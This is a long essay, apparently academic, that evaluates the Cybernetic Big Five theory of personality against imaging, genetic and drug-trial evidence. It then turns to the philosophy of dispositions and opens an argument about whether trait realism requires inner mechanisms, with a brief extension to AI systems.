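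Traits are probabilistic because each person's behaviour varies. The personality psychologist William Fleeson asked people to report repeatedly on what they were doing and feeling. Over a day, the same person acted in both introverted and extraverted ways, but their average levels of this behaviour were very stable from week to week. So a trait makes certain behaviour more likely without fixing what someone will do on a given occasion.

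The word "descriptions" is surprising in a theory about causes. By this definition, Ana's neuroticism is her pattern of worrying, snapping and holding back, and her low threshold explains that pattern. This is close to the dispositional reading of her conscientiousness. The kinds of stimuli in the definition correspond to Alston's opportunities, since a person can show a trait only when a relevant stimulus is present.

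DeYoung recognises a second use of trait words, close to the causal reading, in which they refer to the level at which the underlying processes typically operate. He accepts this use as shorthand but advises psychologists to be careful with it. They know fairly well which behaviour "extraversion" covers but much less about what produces it, and a questionnaire score isn't a validated measure of any particular process.

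He still depicts traits as causes of health, careers and relationships, arguing that consistent behaviour has consequences. If Ana loses clients because she regularly fails to return calls, though, her behaviour causes the loss and the mechanism produces the behaviour. A trait realist who wants to explain what people do by their conscientiousness or neuroticism must therefore be talking about the mechanism.

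Boag would ask whether "reward sensitivity" is any better than "extraversion", since it also names a tendency. It is a partial improvement because it connects sociability with behavior that a questionnaire about sociability doesn't cover, such as learning faster when correct answers earn a reward. But it doesn't describe the brain process responsible. DeYoung reasonably thinks a psychological account of mechanisms can be useful before anyone has fully translated it into biology, but such an account only partly meets Boag's demand for an independently described cause.

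### Characteristic adaptations in the two theories

DeYoung takes the term "characteristic adaptations" from the literature that McCrae and Costa helped to shape, but he distinguishes adaptations from traits differently. McCrae and Costa count any lasting pattern shaped by experience as an adaptation, because in their theory experience can't shape basic tendencies. For DeYoung, such a pattern is a trait if it responds to something found in every culture, and an adaptation otherwise. Argumentativeness and a general concern with preventing mishaps are traits, while being a trial lawyer and checking the stove before leaving home are adaptations. He sorts all adaptations into goals, interpretations and strategies, whereas McCrae and Costa gave open-ended lists of habits, attitudes, skills and roles.

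DeYoung's theory also allows adaptations to change traits, whereas in Five-Factor Theory they only express them. For example, someone low in conscientiousness might decide to put a career ahead of a favourite pastime. With less competition from the pastime, the brain systems that protect long-term goals could become more effective, and the person might end up more conscientious in general. DeYoung also thinks McCrae and Costa's exception for drugs and psychotherapy undermines their position.

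DeYoung's distinction between traits and adaptations also has difficulties. Many questionnaire items describe adaptations, such as enjoying meeting people in bars. DeYoung replies that a total over many such items can still measure a trait if the same trait influences all of them. He expects all genetic influence on adaptations to pass through traits, so Kandler and colleagues' results on interests and values are also awkward for his theory. He adds that researchers may find it extremely difficult to identify and measure all the relevant traits. He is right, but this also means that a failed test of his prediction would prove little.

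### Did the factors come first?

Psychologists found five factors in questionnaire data, and DeYoung then looked for functions that would explain them. An inventive theorist might have explained four or six factors just as well. When some researchers found a sixth factor, honesty-humility, DeYoung placed it under Politeness.

The cycle alone doesn't explain why there are five traits. It has five stages, but DeYoung rejects an earlier theory that paired each stage with one trait, because most mechanisms affect several stages. Extraversion, for example, influences which goals a person adopts, how vigorously she pursues them and how much she enjoys success. The cycle doesn't require Agreeableness, since a solitary creature could pursue goals without it. DeYoung also admits that he can't explain why each trait has exactly two aspects.

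*Critical Analysis of The Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (Andres, 2021), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, raises a similar objection. Andres judges the theory by seven criteria, including coherence, prediction and openness to refutation, and concludes that it is a strong candidate for a general theory of personality. But he thinks a good theory should predict which traits are possible before factor analysis supplies a list. His example is the biologist Richard Alexander, who worked out from the evolution of social insects what diet, living conditions and social relationships a mammal with a similar society would have. Alexander did this before he knew that the naked mole-rat fitted the description.

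DeYoung's theory can't yet do anything comparable. Andres points to a study of forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon that did not clearly find the Big Five. The people there may have the usual mechanisms but vary less, or the questionnaire may not have suited them well. Either explanation would reconcile the result with the theory, but the theory did not predict that this group would be an exception.

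It is reasonable to propose a function for a factor after finding the factor, just as anatomists knew about the heart long before they knew that it circulates blood. The proposed functions should be judged by whether they lead to new predictions, and some do. DeYoung expects Assertiveness and Enthusiasm to have opposite effects just after someone reaches an intermediate goal. Enthusiastic people should relax for a while and enjoy it, while assertive people should press on. This prediction couldn't be derived from the questionnaire correlations, which show that the two aspects go together.

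Other theorists have proposed roughly similar functions for the traits, which DeYoung finds unsurprising because they all draw on the same research. The differences may be more useful: Denissen and Penke link neuroticism to a fear of social exclusion, whereas DeYoung links it to threat of any kind. If DeYoung is right, neurotic people should also react strongly to threats that aren't social, such as a computer losing a file without anyone else finding out.

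Andres objects more narrowly that aggression can indicate either low Politeness or high Volatility. DeYoung would separate anger, which reflects Volatility, from restraint, which reflects Politeness. A volatile but polite person gets furious and says nothing, while a calm but impolite person insults someone without being angry. Questionnaires that measure only aggressive behaviour can't distinguish between these people, so better measures are needed.

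This theory also has to account for differences between patterns across a group and patterns within one person. In a study of managers, those who were more conscientious in general were less neurotic, but individual managers felt more neurotic when they were acting more conscientiously. DeYoung suggests that working hard towards a goal makes threats to it more noticeable, while over the years conscientious work prevents many of the failures that people worry about. He calls this speculative, but because his theory describes a process inside one person, it can at least offer an explanation for both patterns, unlike a list of factors.

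### Later versions and a rival

The metatraits have attracted particular doubt, because desirable traits can seem to go together when people describe themselves too favourably. According to the University of Minnesota's *Stability and Plasticity*, DeYoung's team has since tested competing explanations with self-reports, peer reports and data from several cultures, and found strong evidence that the two metatraits are more than statistical artefacts. Even if the metatraits are real, they could have causes other than serotonin and dopamine.

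With the psychologist Robert Krueger, DeYoung has extended the theory to mental disorder. In their view, an extreme trait isn't a disorder if the person can still make progress towards her goals. Ana, whose high neuroticism makes her worry more than most people, would have a disorder only if she persistently failed to reach goals that matter to her and couldn't find workable new ones.

In *Integrating Cybernetic Big Five Theory with the free energy principle*, Adam Safron and DeYoung also tried to give the theory a more general foundation by combining it with a framework for explaining how complex systems persist. As *Embodied Cognition and the Structure of Personality* summarises the framework, an organism keeps itself going by reducing the errors in its predictions, which it can do by updating its beliefs or acting on the world. Stability and Plasticity are central to this version of the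 theory. The change could help make terms like "psychological entropy" more exact, but researchers would still have to find out which brain processes differ between a calm person and an anxious one.

*The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer's disease*, a recent review, treats serotonin and dopamine as parts of larger regulatory systems rather than isolated causes of traits. This is a sensible reading of DeYoung's hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a drug that changes serotonin might shift Stability in some people and not in others, depending on the rest of the system.

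In *A general motivational architecture for human and animal personality*, Del Giudice argues that current approaches lack an account of the core mechanisms of motivation and how they work together. He proposes an architecture of these mechanisms for both humans and other animals, and wants researchers to model how it produces stable differences in behaviour.

Computer models could test both approaches. Stephen Read and colleagues have built one in which extraversion, neuroticism and a trait similar to conscientiousness are parameters of an artificial system that pursues goals, and DeYoung hopes more traits will be added. Researchers could give thousands of simulated people the same mechanisms, vary the parameters independently, and factor-analyse the resulting behaviour. If the Big Five factors appeared without anyone building them in, that would largely answer the objection that DeYoung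 fitted the functions to the factors.

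## Evidence from brains and drugs

DeYoung's theory specifies which brain systems should differ between anxious and calm people, so researchers can look for those differences. On his University of Minnesota research page, he describes mapping traits onto their sources in brain function as a long-term goal.

A correlation between a trait and some feature of the brain would only be a start. Everything people do depends on their brains, so extraverts' brains must differ somehow from introverts', even if "extravert" merely summarises how someone has behaved. Hilger and Markett therefore want researchers to find stable differences between people's brains, match them to known traits, show that different traits depend on separable systems, and use those systems to predict what people do in situations where the trait is relevant. Most imaging studies attempt only the second step, matching brain differences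 to traits.

### The size and shape of the brain

In *Testing Predictions From Personality Neuroscience*, DeYoung and colleagues (2010) predicted which brain regions would vary with each trait, then scanned 116 healthy adults. Software stretched or shrank each brain image to fit a reference brain, and the amount of stretching or shrinking at each point showed how large that part of the brain was. The researchers compared these volumes with Big Five scores, controlling for age, sex and overall brain size.

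The results supported the predictions for four traits. Extraverts had a larger medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people judge rewards. Conscientious people had a larger middle frontal gyrus, which is involved in planning and self-control. Agreeableness varied with the volume of regions that people use to interpret one another's intentions, and neuroticism varied with the volume of regions that respond to threat and punishment. The study found no clear result for openness.

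This was a sensible study for its time, but 116 people are too few to detect small associations. If the true correlation between a region's volume and a trait is 0.10, a sample of 116 has about a one-in-five chance of producing a significant result, even in a single test. As in the early candidate-gene studies, any significant result would be a large overestimate, because a correlation must be at least 0.18 to reach significance in a sample this small.

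Avinun, Israel and colleagues scanned 1,107 university students, a sample nearly ten times as large, for *Little Evidence for Associations Between the Big Five Personality Traits and Variability in Brain Gray or White Matter* (2020). They measured the thickness and surface area of the cortex, the volume of deeper structures and the condition of the white matter, which connects brain regions. They found only one significant association, a weak one between higher conscientiousness and a smaller surface area in the superior temporal gyrus, a region at the side of the brain. Earlier studies had not found this, so they advised caution about it.

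A true correlation of 0.18 would have been almost impossible to miss in a sample that large. The study didn't repeat DeYoung's method exactly, and students differ less in age and education than the general population. Still, its results make large associations between the Big Five and these measures unlikely.

*"Nothing to see here"* (Chen and Canli, 2022) is a review and meta-analysis of published studies of brain structure and the Big Five. The findings varied widely, and no trait had a replicable association with brain structure. The studies used different questionnaires, scanners and methods of analysis, which could hide some real associations. But if the associations were strong, some should have appeared despite those differences.

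The most encouraging structural result is that people high in neuroticism had less surface area in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in emotion and in thinking about other people. Valk (2020) examined this association and 17 others between personality and the local structure of the cortex in 1,102 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, an American imaging study that includes many twins. Only this association replicated in both of two further samples. Comparisons between relatives suggested shared genetic influences in 10 of the 18.

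Some of the other 17 associations may be real, because one of the two further samples had only 209 people, and a true correlation of 0.10 would be significant in only about 30% of samples that small. But Avinun and colleagues did not find the association with neuroticism in a sample larger than either of those two.

Results also depend on what researchers control for. Suppose being male correlates at 0.4 with the size of a brain region and at −0.2 with neuroticism. Size and neuroticism will then correlate at −0.08 (0.4 × −0.2) even if they are unrelated within each sex, and in a sample of 1,100 that correlation would be statistically significant. Controlling for sex removes this false result, but controlling for overall brain size could remove a real one if the trait is related to the size of the whole brain.

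Hyatt and colleagues (2020) showed in *The quandary of covarying* that such choices can change the results. When they analysed data from about 1,100 people with different sets of control variables, different regions seemed to be associated with the same psychological characteristic. Avinun and colleagues checked several of these choices by testing whether sex altered the associations, controlling for the other four traits, dividing the brain into regions in another way and looking at facets instead of broad traits. The results remained mostly null, so an unlucky choice of method probably doesn't explain them.

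These findings count against the idea that each trait depends heavily on the size of one brain region. They are less of a problem for DeYoung's account of traits as settings, because two thermostats can switch on at different temperatures without differing in size. A standard structural scan also combines tens of thousands of nerve cells into each point of the image, and it can't show how strongly those cells respond to a threat.

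### Activity and connections

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen levels, which change with the activity of nerve cells. Two regions are functionally connected if their signals tend to rise and fall together. Researchers often measure this while people lie in the scanner without a task. Hilger and Markett explain that trait theory assumes part of the system behind a trait persists even when no situation activates it, so a scan at rest might reveal it.

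A brain map with 360 regions has 64,620 pairs of regions. With so many connections and only a few hundred people, some combination of connections can easily fit the sample by chance. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation, building a statistical model on some people and using it to predict the scores of others.

In *Resting-state functional brain connectivity best predicts the personality dimension of openness to experience*, Dubois, Galdi and colleagues (2018) tried to predict five personality traits from brain scans of 884 people in the Human Connectome Project. They tested three ways of removing noise from the scans, two ways of aligning and dividing the brains, and three prediction models, using scans from two separate sessions. Openness was the only trait they could predict reliably. Predictions for the other four were weaker and not significant.

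Even for openness, the best predictions correlated at only 0.24 with people's actual scores. They reduced the squared error by 2.4% compared with guessing the average score for everyone. For a short intelligence test, the corresponding figures were 0.26 and 4.4%. The researchers had statistically removed differences in fluid intelligence before predicting openness, so the openness result doesn't simply reflect intelligence.

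Dubois and colleagues could also predict a broader factor that depended mostly on openness and roughly resembled DeYoung's Plasticity. Their predictions correlated 0.27 with the observed scores and accounted for 5% of the variance. This fits DeYoung's theory but doesn't show that dopamine is responsible, because a model that combines thousands of connections can predict a trait without identifying which of them, if any, produce it.

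A narrower study gives DeYoung's theory better support. He thinks conscientiousness depends partly on a network that redirects attention, which would help people keep to their goals. Sassenberg, Burton and colleagues (2023) measured how efficiently information could pass between that network's regions. In samples of 244, 239 and 1,000 people, the efficiency of one set of regions was associated with conscientiousness. The largest sample came from the Human Connectome Project, where Dubois and colleagues could not predict conscientiousness. Both results could be right, because an association in one network may be real but too weak for a whole-brain model to predict anyone's score.

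Three samples provide much stronger evidence than one, and the theory had pointed to this network beforehand. But the study doesn't show that an efficient network makes people conscientious. Years of planning and finishing tasks might make the network more efficient, or sleep might affect both conscientiousness and the network's efficiency.

### How many people a study needs

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) started a dispute with *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. They used three large datasets totaling about 50,000 people and correlated many features of brain structure and function with measures such as cognitive ability and mental health. Ignoring sign, the median correlation was 0.01, only 1% of the correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest to replicate was 0.16.

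At the time, a typical imaging study had about 25 participants. In samples that small, 99% of estimates fall within about 0.52 of the true correlation, so two teams could report clear associations in opposite directions by chance alone. A single test needs about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06. Testing thousands of brain features at once requires a stricter significance threshold, and therefore even more people.

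Most of these correlations didn't involve the Big Five, and many came from children. The warning still seems to apply to studies that search the whole brain for simple correlations with scores on a personality questionnaire, since Avinun and colleagues found so little with 1,107 people.

DeYoung and many co-authors replied in 2022 that detecting such associations does not always require thousands of people. DeYoung, Hilger and colleagues (2025) developed the argument in *Beyond Increasing Sample Sizes*. They accept that most studies of differences between people need at least hundreds of participants. But the number depends on the size of the effect, and they think better designs can make effects larger.

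They suggest giving people a task that matches the trait. A researcher studying extraversion might scan people while they win and lose money, because differences in how strongly they respond to rewards may not appear at rest. They also suggest locating each person's own brain regions, as Sassenberg and colleagues did, rather than assuming that the borders are the same in everyone, and combining many brain features in cross-validated models. Spisak, Bingel and Wager reported in 2023 that such models could replicate with samples of hundreds of people or fewer for measures such as cognitive ability.

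Their remaining suggestion is to measure both the brain and the trait more reliably. Random error weakens a correlation according to this formula:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of brain measure × reliability of questionnaire)

Suppose the true correlation between a trait and a brain measure is 0.30, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the brain measure 0.4. The observed correlation will be about 0.17, and a study would need about 270 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If longer scans raised the brain measure's reliability to 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.24, and about 135 people would be enough. Hilger and Markett report that single connections have poor to medium reliability, while the overall pattern of a person's connections is fairly reliable, so there is room to make brain measures more reliable.

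Better measurement can't make every association large, though. With the same two reliabilities (0.8 and 0.4), an observed correlation of 0.06 corresponds to a true correlation of only 0.11. Even with perfect measures, researchers would need around 700 people to detect it. More elaborate methods also give researchers more choices, which makes chance findings more likely unless they fix the analysis in advance or repeat it in a new sample.

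Both sides therefore reject the small studies that much of personality neuroscience used to rely on. DeYoung and colleagues make a good case that studies don't always need thousands of people, but methods that could work with smaller samples haven't yet found a mechanism for each of the Big Five.

### Which cells use the genes

The Revived Genomics of Personality Consortium used genetic evidence to study the brain. Cell types differ in which genes they use, so if the genes linked to extraversion were especially active in dopamine neurons, that would suggest those neurons are involved in extraversion.

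The team first combined the associations of all the variants in or near each gene into one score for the gene. It then compared the scores of genes that are especially active in a given cell type with the scores of all other genes:

z_g = b_0 + b_1 S_g + covariates + e_g

Here z_g measures how strongly gene g is associated with the trait, and S_g is 1 if the gene belongs to the cell type's set and 0 if it doesn't. The covariates adjust for factors such as gene length. If b_1 is clearly above zero, geneticists say the set is "enriched" for the trait. Suppose b_1 is 0.10 for dopamine neurons and 0.25 for several kinds of cortical neuron. The dopamine neurons may then be enriched, but less so than those cortical neurons.

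Schwaba and colleagues report in their preprint that genes active in the prefrontal cortex were enriched for every trait except agreeableness, the trait for which they had found the fewest variants. This fits theories that emphasise the prefrontal cortex in personality development, but it doesn't identify a mechanism. The prefrontal cortex is involved in most complicated behaviour, and geneticists have found similar enrichment for schizophrenia and years of education.

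Gene sets that ranked high for enrichment in one trait also tended to rank high in the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.72, even though the genetic correlations between the traits themselves were mostly weak, averaging 0.19 when their signs are ignored. The team told one of the referees that it had analysed each trait separately, so the much larger amount of data on neuroticism couldn't have affected the other results.

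The variants linked to extraversion and conscientiousness are therefore mostly different, but they seem to affect similar kinds of cells. According to Five-Factor Theory, each trait has a separate biological source, but these tests didn't reveal five. The tests are fairly crude, though. Any psychological trait would probably involve genes that help nerve cells communicate, even if each trait had its own source.

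The team also tested the chemical hypotheses that DeYoung and others had proposed, in which dopamine matters most for extraversion and openness, and serotonin for the other three traits. It used lists of genes that are especially active in particular cell types in mouse brains and postmortem human brains. Several kinds of dopamine and serotonin neuron were enriched for some traits at the usual 5% threshold, but none ranked among the most enriched neurons by either effect size or statistical significance. Schwaba and colleagues concluded that the greater prominence of these neurons in the literature was "not warranted".

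One of the referees whose reports Nature published was even more impressed, writing, "The most profound findings, in my opinion, are the null findings". The referee listed the result on dopamine and serotonin first and said that the two hypotheses had dominated the field for decades. In response, the team mentioned the result in the article's introduction. But the referee had admitted to not being an expert in genetics, and wrongly claimed in the same list of null findings that the polygenic indices worked equally well across ancestries.

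The journal's editor later warned the team to be very careful about interpreting null results, and the team replied that the article doesn't treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The tests support the conclusion that the genetic signal is not strongest in dopamine and serotonin neurons, but they don't show that dopamine and serotonin have no influence on personality.

One reason is that the tests concern the cells that make these chemicals, while many of the cells that respond to them are elsewhere. A person with ordinary dopamine neurons might still be very sensitive to rewards because the cells that receive dopamine have more receptors for it. Schizophrenia shows that this is plausible. Nearly all the standard drugs for it block a dopamine receptor, yet when Skene, Bryois and colleagues (2018) compared cell types, they found the genetic signal for schizophrenia mainly in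 neurons other than those that make dopamine, including a type that receives it.

The tests can also miss genes that dopamine neurons share with most other neurons, because those genes aren't on the list for any particular cell type. They cover only common variants, which account for less than a tenth of the differences in each trait, so they would miss a dopamine system altered by rare variants or by experience. Genes may also have acted while the brain was developing, in cells that behave differently in adults.

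These are good reasons not to rule out DeYoung's hypotheses, but they aren't evidence for them. His case would be stronger if he specified which cells should show the signal, since both chemicals affect many circuits.

### Changing neuroticism with a drug

Brain scans and genetic studies compare people who already differ, so experiments that change the brain and then measure personality give more direct evidence of cause. Accidents like Phineas Gage's show that brain damage can alter personality, but they injure many structures at once and aren't randomly assigned. Drug trials assign treatment at random and affect the brain more selectively.

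Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues (2009) ran one of the most informative trials, reported in *Personality Change During Depression Treatment*. They randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to paroxetine (120 people), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60). Paroxetine is an antidepressant that blocks the serotonin transporter. Patients described their own personalities on a short form of the NEO inventory, and clinicians rated their depression on the Hamilton scale. The placebo comparison lasted eight weeks.

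Patients taking paroxetine had a larger drop in neuroticism and a larger rise in extraversion than patients taking the placebo. Both differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for how much each patient's depression had improved (p < 0.001 for neuroticism and p = 0.002 for extraversion).

The adjustment matters because depressed people tend to see themselves negatively. A patient who says "I often feel inferior to others" may be describing the past month rather than a lifelong tendency. Her neuroticism score could fall as she recovers, even if the trait stays the same. Tang and colleagues called this explanation the state effect hypothesis.

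Patients on placebo became much less depressed, improving by 1.2 standard deviations on the Hamilton scale, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 standard deviations and their extraversion rose by only 0.08. Patients on paroxetine whose depression had improved by the same amount reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. Recovery from depression alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the drug's effect on personality.

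When the researchers instead adjusted for the change in neuroticism, paroxetine no longer had a significant advantage over the placebo in relieving depression (p = 0.46). The drug may relieve depression partly by making people less neurotic. Among patients who had responded to paroxetine, those whose neuroticism had fallen more were less likely to relapse. But the researchers did not randomly assign the changes in neuroticism, so something else, such as a less severe illness, could have both lowered neuroticism and protected patients from relapse.

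Cognitive therapy also lowered neuroticism more than the placebo did, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for depression (p = 0.14). This result is compatible with the claim by proponents of Five-Factor Theory that therapy can change traits by curing depression. But with only 60 people in each of these groups, the trial could easily have missed a separate effect of therapy on neuroticism.

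The trial is good evidence that paroxetine changed how patients described themselves in ways that the Hamilton scale didn't capture, but weaker evidence that the drug changed a trait. The Hamilton scale gives a lot of weight to symptoms such as poor sleep, loss of appetite and lack of energy, whereas neuroticism items cover worry, shame and feeling worthless. If the placebo mostly improved sleep and paroxetine mostly relieved worry, two patients could improve equally on the Hamilton scale while only the one taking paroxetine scored lower on neuroticism, even though the drug had changed only that patient's mood.

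Ratings from friends would help, since friends might notice that a patient had stopped losing her temper or avoiding difficult phone calls. It would also help to follow patients after they stopped the drug. If their neuroticism returned to its old level, the drug could still, in DeYoung's theory, have temporarily changed the mechanism behind neuroticism, but that would not be the kind of lasting difference that psychologists usually mean by a trait.

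The trial also doesn't show that people are neurotic because their serotonin systems work differently. Paroxetine could reduce worry by acting on a healthy serotonin system that calms an overactive threat response elsewhere. The rise in extraversion is also hard to explain if each trait depends on a single chemical, because DeYoung links extraversion mainly to dopamine. However, patients who feel less anxious may simply go out more.

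A drug trial could come closer to testing for a common cause by measuring the facets of neuroticism separately. If the drug acts on a common cause, each facet should change in proportion to its loading on the trait. If the drug relieved only worry and left anger and self-consciousness unchanged, the total score would still fall, but the drug would have changed one facet rather than the common cause of them all.

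## Whether realism about human traits depends on mechanisms

Researchers have not yet identified the mechanism behind any of the Big Five. Even so, hardly anyone doubts that some people are more extraverted than others, or that Ana the bookkeeper is careful. Perhaps people take it for granted that there is a mechanism to find, and their belief in traits depends on that assumption. This would matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because people also describe chatbots as friendly or cautious. The argument has four steps:

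1. We are right to treat human traits as real.
2. What makes us right is that an inner mechanism grounds them.
3. The same standard applies to AI systems.
4. So stable behavioural dispositions alone do not give an AI system a character.

Only steps 1 and 2 are about people. If either is false, the argument does not support its conclusion, although the conclusion could still be true for another reason.

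### Whether traits are real

A realist about traits holds that a trait helps explain what a person does and doesn't merely summarise it. People usually assume this in everyday talk. The philosopher John Doris begins *Character and Consistency* with examples such as a man who stays apart at a party because he is shy, and another who will forget a meeting because he is absent-minded.

Alston treats whether someone has a trait as an ordinary empirical question. Ideally, we would test it by checking whether the person takes about the same share of opportunities to show the trait in each large set of situations. If Ana meets 47 of 50 deadlines at one firm, 46 of 50 at the next and 48 of 50 when she works for herself, that is strong evidence of a stable disposition. A colleague who meets 48, 21 and 35 has no such general disposition, though he may have a narrower one that shows only at the first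 firm.

Alston was answering Walter Mischel, an American psychologist who had cited studies in which the same kind of behaviour hardly correlated from one situation to another. Alston agreed that such results can count against a trait. If children's aggression at home did not predict their aggression in the playground, children in general would lack a broad trait of aggressiveness. He gave less weight to failed predictions. If a conscientiousness score doesn't predict students' marks, the students may lack a stable trait, but the questionnaire may also be poor, or marks may depend mostly on other things. He thought that repeated successful predictions give psychologists good evidence of something real.

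By that standard, step 1 is fairly secure for the Big Five, since most adults keep roughly the same rank relative to other people for decades, and their friends' descriptions of them substantially agree with their own. But this evidence consists of behaviour and descriptions of behaviour, so step 2 needs a separate argument.

### Why a disposition seems to need a basis

An ordinary glass is fragile and a toughened glass isn't, even if both sit on a shelf and are never struck. The two glasses then behave in the same way, so the difference between them can't lie in anything they do.

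The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought a glass's fragility had to be grounded in its categorical properties, such as the arrangement of its molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains his objection that, in a glass that never breaks, a disposition with nothing else behind it would point to an event that never happens. On his view, the glass's structure and the laws of nature together make it true that the glass would break if struck, and calling it fragile is a convenient way of talking about that structure.

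The same puzzle arises for people. Suppose Ana and a careless colleague are both asleep. Their behavior is the same, but only Ana would file on time tomorrow. If that is already true tonight, some present difference between them should make it true, and the obvious candidate is a difference in their brains.

Armstrong also argued that a disposition is identical to its basis. By definition, fragility is the property that makes a glass break when someone strikes it. Scientists discover that a certain kind of bonding does this, so fragility is that kind of bonding. Similarly, a detective who finds out who robbed a bank has found the robber. Some other structure could have made glass break, just as someone else could have robbed the bank.

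If Armstrong is right, and conscientiousness is like fragility, then step 2 is true almost by definition, because the trait is whatever inner property produces the careful acts.

### Whether the trait or its basis does the causing

In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) agreed that every disposition has a causal basis but denied that the disposition is identical to that basis. They also claimed that only the basis causes anything.

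The argument that fragility has a causal basis assumes determinism, the view that earlier conditions settle everything that happens. Suppose someone knocks an object. If earlier conditions settle that it won't break, it isn't fragile. If they settle that it will, then something is sufficient to cause the break, and the object's own contribution is the causal basis of its fragility.

One argument against identifying a disposition with its physical basis is that things can be fragile for different reasons. Some have an irregular atomic structure, and others have weak bonds between their molecules. If fragility were identical to each of these properties, the two properties would be identical to each other, which they clearly aren't.

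The claim about causing then follows. If the weak bonds and the blow are enough to break the object, its fragility plays no part in causing the break. A fragile object has some property that makes it break easily, and that property, rather than the fragility itself, causes it to break when struck.

This implies, oddly, that Ana is conscientious but her conscientiousness never makes her file anything, because some state of her brain causes all her filing. A realist who accepts this can say only that the word "conscientious" indicates that such a state exists. Realism would then depend heavily on mechanisms.

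Other philosophers reject this reasoning. Jonathan Schaffer points out that when a rock smashes a window, each half of the rock would have been enough to break it, yet both halves are causes. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, denies that one complete explanation excludes all others. In *Are dispositions causally relevant?* (2005), she argues that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance. One proposed test is whether the effect depends on the cause. Ana's conscientiousness passes that test if she would have filed late had she been less conscientious.

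McKitrick uses a crystal wine glass and an eggshell as examples of things that are fragile for different reasons. Suppose a box containing both falls off a lorry and they break. A chemist could explain why the bonds in the glass gave way, and give a different explanation for the shell. If we say only that both were fragile, we leave out the chemistry, but we can infer that other fragile things in the box would probably have broken too. Similarly, a manager who knows that Ana is conscientious knows something useful that a scan of her brain might not reveal. A trait can therefore help to explain behaviour without being identical to a mechanism, though it may still need one to exist.

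### Ryle and bare dispositions

Ryle denied that trait words name hidden causes, and he also argued that a trait is the wrong kind of thing to be a cause. As *The Material Mind* explains, politeness lasts for years, while passing the salt happens at a particular moment, so Ryle looked for the cause of the act in an event just before it.

But a steady condition can be a cause. *The Material Mind* gives the example of an electric current. If a 12-volt battery drives a current through a wire with a resistance of 6 ohms, the current will be 2 amperes for as long as the voltage and resistance stay the same. They determine the current even though nothing changes. So the fact that traits last doesn't stop them from being causes.

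Petersson (1999) objects to Ryle on different grounds. Like Alston, he holds that calling something fragile makes a claim about its inner nature. Most people seem to assume the same. If a surgeon told us that a shy man's brain was no different from a bold man's, we would suspect that the difference lay in their circumstances.

Ryle could accept all this and still reject step 2, since he denied only that trait words refer to such structures. Even if every conscientious person has a mechanism behind their careful acts, we might be right to call them conscientious because of how they act and would act. A defender of step 2 must therefore show both that mechanisms exist and that they make trait claims correct.

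McKitrick goes further and defends the possibility of bare dispositions, which have no separate basis. One argument for them is that an electron is disposed to repel other electrons, yet experiments have found no parts inside it that could explain why. Neil Williams replies that an electron might have a categorical property that isn't an arrangement of parts, and that physicists might never detect this property because they learn about particles only by bombarding them and watching how they react.

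Other critics object that if bare dispositions existed, a statement about what would happen could be true with nothing else making it true. In *The bare metaphysical possibility of bare dispositions*, McKitrick considers such objections and finds no reason to deny that bare dispositions are possible. Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, argues, by contrast, that a physical object with a disposition must have an intrinsic characteristic that gives it that disposition.

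We can understand Ana without settling this question. An electron may have no parts, but Ana has a brain with billions of nerve cells, and nobody seriously suggests that her carefulness is independent of them. Still, if physicists proved that no mechanism underlies an electron's charge, they wouldn't conclude that electrons are uncharged. The idea of a real disposition therefore doesn't obviously include the idea of a mechanism, even if every human trait has one.

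### Real patterns

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered another way to be a realist in *Real Patterns* (1991). He proposed that a pattern in data is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing every item. The pattern can be imperfect, since a description that allows for exceptions can still be efficient.

Suppose someone wants to record whether Ana met each of 1,000 deadlines. Writing a 1 or a 0 for each takes 1,000 bits. If she met 950 of them and the misses are scattered at random, an efficient code needs only about 286 bits. The record of a colleague who met a random 500 would still take the full 1,000. Ana's punctuality is a real pattern in the sense that it makes her record shorter to encode, whatever is happening in her brain.

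Dennett's proposal explains how we can be right about a pattern without knowing its cause, but a trait realist also expects the pattern to continue. If a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row, the run has a very short description, but it gives us no reason to bet on heads next time. A two-headed coin would produce the same run, and betting on heads would be safe. The record is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the coins. If Ana's record supports predictions, as the two-headed coin's does, something must keep the pattern going.

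### Three strengths of the claim

That "something" could be quite specific or hardly specific at all, so step 2 has a weak, a medium and a strong version:

- The some-basis version requires only that something in the person produces the behaviour.
- The unified-basis version requires one cause, or one connected system, to produce all the kinds of behaviour that belong to the trait.
- The shared-basis version requires the same kind of cause in everyone who has the trait.

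Even the weakest version can exclude people whose behaviour fits the trait. Suppose Ana files on time only because her husband reminds her every morning. She reliably meets deadlines, but a large part of the cause is outside her. McKitrick argues that some dispositions do depend on surroundings. A town stops being vulnerable when somebody builds a fortress around it, although the town itself hasn't changed. Ana's punctuality could be a real disposition of that kind.

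We would still hesitate to call Ana conscientious. We could see why without examining her brain, by sending her husband away for a month. If she then filed late, she would lack the wider disposition we expect of a conscientious person. In this case, looking for an inner basis and testing her behaviour broadly enough would lead us to the same conclusion.

Alston gives a good counterexample to the unified-basis version. A man might try to take charge whenever he is in company. Sometimes he wants reassurance of his worth and believes he will get it by dominating others. At other times he fears what might happen if someone else were in control. As long as one motive or the other is strong enough in every gathering, he is consistently domineering, although no single motive produces all of this behaviour.

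The acts grouped under a trait can be just as varied as the motives, as with creativity. Alston points out that nobody expects a creative composer to be equally creative in science or in running an institution. Distinguishing people who are creative in some way from people who aren't creative in any way is still useful, and a trait word can pick out a real difference between people even if it doesn't name one thing inside them.

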